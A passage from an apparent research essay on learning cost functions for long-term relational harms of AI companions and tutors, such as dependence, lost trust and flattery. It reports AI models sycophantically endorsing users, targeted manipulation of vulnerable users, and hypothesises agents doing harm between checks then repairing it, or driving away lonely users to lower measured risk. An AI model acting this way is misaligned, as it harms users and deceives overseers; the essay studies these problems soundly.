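Some methods look at several turns of a conversation. *MTSA* (2025) trains a model against an automated attacker and accounts for future rewards in the dialogue, on the grounds that toxicity accumulates from turn to turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) scores safety at every turn and studies how the *hazard rate*, the chance of a first failure at a given turn, changes during a conversation. TraCeS similarly follows an episode until a violation. But the measurement ends with the conversation, so it misses harm to a user that builds up over months of conversations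 that are each harmless on their own.

Learning a cost for the whole relationship would require judges to compare histories. Someone who has two conversations a week with 20 messages each exchanges 2,080 messages in a year, so comparing two such histories would mean reading more than 4,000. Comparing people's later outcomes would be more practical, but it brings back the problem of working out which messages contributed to them.

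### Which assumptions hold

The methods in this field rest on assumptions that suit robots better than relationships:

| Assumption | Does relational harm meet it? | Which methods depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's behaviour responds to the harm | Seldom, because these relationships are new | Methods that learn from demonstrations |
| The reward is known | Roughly for tutoring, hardly for companionship | Most ICRL methods, though not that of Lindner and colleagues |
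| The record shows the relevant state | No, much of a person's life is missing | RLSF and most ICRL methods; sequence models need enough clues to infer it |
| A violation is irreversible | Only sometimes | TraCeS and its forerunner |
| The labelling rule stays the same | Doubtful | RLSF, TraCeS and SABRE |
| The agent caused the harm | Shown for attachment over four weeks, unclear for lasting damage | Any use of a cost learned from flags or outcomes to change behaviour |

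Demonstrations may still be useful for some harms. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was, but eleven AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. If we assume that people who give advice want the writer's approval, the community gave up an easy reward by disagreeing, and ICRL would infer that undeserved endorsement is forbidden. That seems a sensible rule, but strangers on a forum have no friendship to lose, and other readers may reward them for being blunt. If they wanted the readers' approval instead, they gave up nothing by disagreeing, and ICRL could not infer the rule from their behavior.

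Psychotherapists might be better experts on dependence, since many plan for the end of treatment. But their sessions are confidential, and we can learn little from an hour a week about how to behave with someone who can start a conversation at any time.

Even professionals disagree about how to label these harms. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies about mental health and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. If each question had a right answer and the clinicians made independent mistakes, 74% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time. Error rates of 10–20% made TraCeS exceed its cost limit on some tasks. Real disagreement may be harder to handle than random errors, because some clinicians may consistently accept more reliance than others.

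The agent can also change how people judge harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions moved people's view of the AI 14 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale. Someone who now thinks of the AI as a friend may no longer regard daily reliance on it as a problem. If users label their own relationships, they could report less harm even as the harm grows. Independent judges would avoid this, but they know less about the person's life.

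### When loneliness looks like harm

Loneliness may lead people to use a companion chatbot more. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but could not establish whether the chatbot had replaced their friends or filled an existing gap. A third factor that affects both the agent's behaviour and the outcome is called a *confounder*, and it can reverse the sign of a learned cost.

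Suppose 1,000 people use a companion app, of whom 200 were lonely when they started. A year later, researchers record who has become isolated. In this invented example, heavy use reduces everyone's risk by a fifth:

| At the start | Use | People | Isolated a year later | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Heavy | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Lonely | Light | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Not lonely | Heavy | 100 | 4 | 4% |
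| Not lonely | Light | 700 | 35 | 5% |

Suppose a learner is given only how much each person uses the app and whether they became isolated. In its data, 64 of 250 heavy users became isolated (25.6%), compared with 60 of 750 light users (8%), so heavy use appears to triple the risk. If the learner converts these rates to costs as TraCeS does, heavy use gets a cost of 0.30 and light use 0.08. With the usual TraCeS budget of 0.105, only about one person in ten could remain a heavy user. If the app pushed everyone to light use, the average learned cost would fall from 0.14 to 0.08, but the number of isolated people would rise from 124 to 140. Most of the extra harm would be to people who were already lonely.

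Recording loneliness would correct the estimate in this example, because heavy users do better among people who are equally lonely. Loneliness has to be measured before the app could have affected it. If the app makes people lonely, comparing people who are equally lonely at the end would hide that harm.

Even a correct estimate of risk can lead to bad behaviour if the agent can influence which users stay. Among the 800 people who were not lonely, 4.9% became isolated, compared with 12.4% overall. An app could therefore more than halve the average risk among its users by being unpleasant to lonely users until they left. To prevent this, the designer should average over everyone who started, including those who leave.

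The studies of real users have the same difficulty to different degrees. Fang and colleagues assigned people to voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so longer use could have caused dependence or resulted from it. In the study of Character.AI users, well-being after a year was associated with engagement measured in the same follow-up survey. Once the analysis controlled for that engagement, engagement at the start had no direct association with later well-being. Someone who lost a close friend during the year might have turned to a chatbot and also felt worse, even if the chatbot didn't cause the decline.

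Kirk and colleagues avoid this problem because they randomly assigned people to versions of the AI. An agent also needs this kind of comparison because it chooses its own behaviour, not how lonely its users are. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking AI and lower with the most extreme version, so a cost function that rose steadily with warmth would be wrong at the top of the scale.

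Randomised trials need many people to detect these harms, though. One extra case of dependency per 23 people corresponds to a rise from about 21% to 25%. A new trial would need nearly 1,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. That trial would estimate the effect of a whole style of conversation, and estimating the effect of each kind of reply in each situation would take many more people.

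### When trust comes back

Lost trust can return, and a dependent person can become independent again. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second time had stopped using Character.AI. Heavy use is evidently not permanent for everyone, although people who used it more intensively at the start were less likely to have stopped. The figures don't show whether those who stopped had been harmed, or whether they felt better afterwards.

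TraCeS cannot represent recovery, because the probability that an episode is still acceptable can only fall. Suppose an assistant breaks a promise in every relationship, and trust later returns in half of them. A judge checks each relationship after the broken promise and again at the end, and labels it by whether trust exists at that moment. For a repaired relationship, the correct probabilities would be 0 after the broken promise and 1 at the end. Because the model can't raise the probability, its best fit is one third at both points. Breaking the promise then costs 1.10 instead of the maximum, and the model still gives the repaired relationship a two-thirds probability of being unacceptable. These costs don't describe what happened accurately, but an agent would still have a reason to attempt repair, because the model assigns a large cost to failing to repair the relationship.

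A better cost function for recoverable harm would add up the level of harm in each session. If trust is missing for two sessions, the cost is 2, and if it is missing for 15, the cost is 15, so early repair reduces the cost by 13. The learner then needs repeated measurements of the harm and a model that allows it to decrease. Permanent harm, such as passing the point of no return in the tutoring example, should have a separate cost and budget. Otherwise an agent could offset a permanent loss with many small improvements elsewhere.

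Penalizing by level creates a new loophole. An agent that knows when the checks happen can do harm between them and repair it before the next one. Checks at random times make this harder if the agent cannot predict them.

The definition of recovery also matters. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the endorsing AI increased trust by 6–9% while making people less willing to mend their own relationships. A cost function that counted every rise in trust as an improvement would therefore reward flattery. A designer wants people to trust the system about as much as it deserves, and measuring this requires someone to check how reliable its advice is. An apology that restored a user's confidence in bad advice would be a further harm.

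### An experiment where dependence is known

None of the constraint-learning studies discussed so far has produced a learned cost that captures a relational harm. The closest are Safe RLHF, which scores single replies, and Picano and Niyato's conversation planner, which uses relationship stages that its designers specified in advance.

An experiment with simulated students could test whether recovery is possible at all. The tutoring example can supply the hidden rules, with a few additions. Dependence becomes self-reinforcing at 2 for some students, 3 for others and 5 for the rest. Some students are struggling from the start, so they ask for more solutions and also do worse later for unrelated reasons. A language model writes each student's messages based on these hidden facts, and the learner sees only the conversation. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

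1. Generate 20-session records from several tutors. Some know about dependence and some don't, and one chooses at random when to solve and when to coach.
2. Produce the labels that each method needs, in batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. These include flags on whole runs, checks partway through and occasional tests without the assistant.
3. Learn a cost with a demonstration method, RLSF, TraCeS and a sequence model trained on the test results. Add a simple rival that just counts solved exercises.
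4. Train a new tutor on each learned cost, and follow its students for another 20 sessions after the last label.
5. Repeat everything with one assumption broken at a time, for instance by letting students recover, hiding some of the complaints or changing the teacher's standard halfway through.

The experimenters wrote the rules, so they know the right answer. Over 20 sessions, the best tutor that never passes the point of no return solves 10 exercises for the most vulnerable students, 11 for the middle group and 12 for the most resilient. A learned cost should bring a tutor close to these numbers without letting students become permanently dependent. Among students for whom the tutor has solved the same number of exercises, the cost should be higher for those with more hidden dependence. It should not penalise helping a struggling student who is still independent. A method that can't beat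 the simple count in this setting is unlikely to work with real people.

Success would prove less, because the simulated students follow an invented rule and the language model may express dependence more plainly than people do. Williams and colleagues had to use a stronger model to simulate users in some conversations because they found a small one too unrealistic.

The next test could use the measurements that Kirk and colleagues already have for five versions of the same AI. A researcher could learn a cost function from the participants who met four of the versions, then use it to predict attachment in those who met the fifth. Leaving out the moderately relationship-seeking version, where attachment peaked, would make this a demanding test. It would test the cost function on real people and a real effect of the AI's behaviour without exposing anyone to further harm, but the effect it would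 test for is attachment, which is not necessarily harmful.

### Is it worth trying?

The best argument for a learned cost is that models trained on immediate approval already receive a signal about relationships, and that signal rewards flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, though the same replies made them less willing to apologise. A rough cost based on later outcomes could offset some of this pressure. Learning the cost could also reveal combinations of behaviour that no reviewer would think to write down, and Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that such combinations matter more than any one sign.

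There are also serious arguments against it. Outcome labels for lasting harm exist only if some people have been harmed. The learned cost function may penalise helping lonely people, and an agent that optimises it will search for harms it does not cover. A model that can estimate how dependent someone is could also be used to keep that person dependent. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the ability to recognise vulnerable users made the targeted manipulation possible.

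Another, simpler option is to train the model on descriptions of good and bad replies. OpenAI worked with clinicians to write such descriptions for emotionally reliant users, and estimates that replies falling short of them became about 80% less common after training. This didn't require labels that take a year to collect or a theory of how dependence develops. But the 80% figure measures how well replies follow the clinicians' guidance, and we don't know whether users became less dependent.

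A reasonable first step is to use a learned cost only as an alarm. An agent that is not trained on the cost has no incentive to evade it, and a false alarm leads to a closer look instead of a colder reply to someone who is lonely. The people who respond to the alarms can also test their accuracy by randomly offering some of the flagged users a different style of help and comparing how the two groups are doing months later. A designer would have grounds to train on the cost once those comparisons showed that lowering it leaves people better off.
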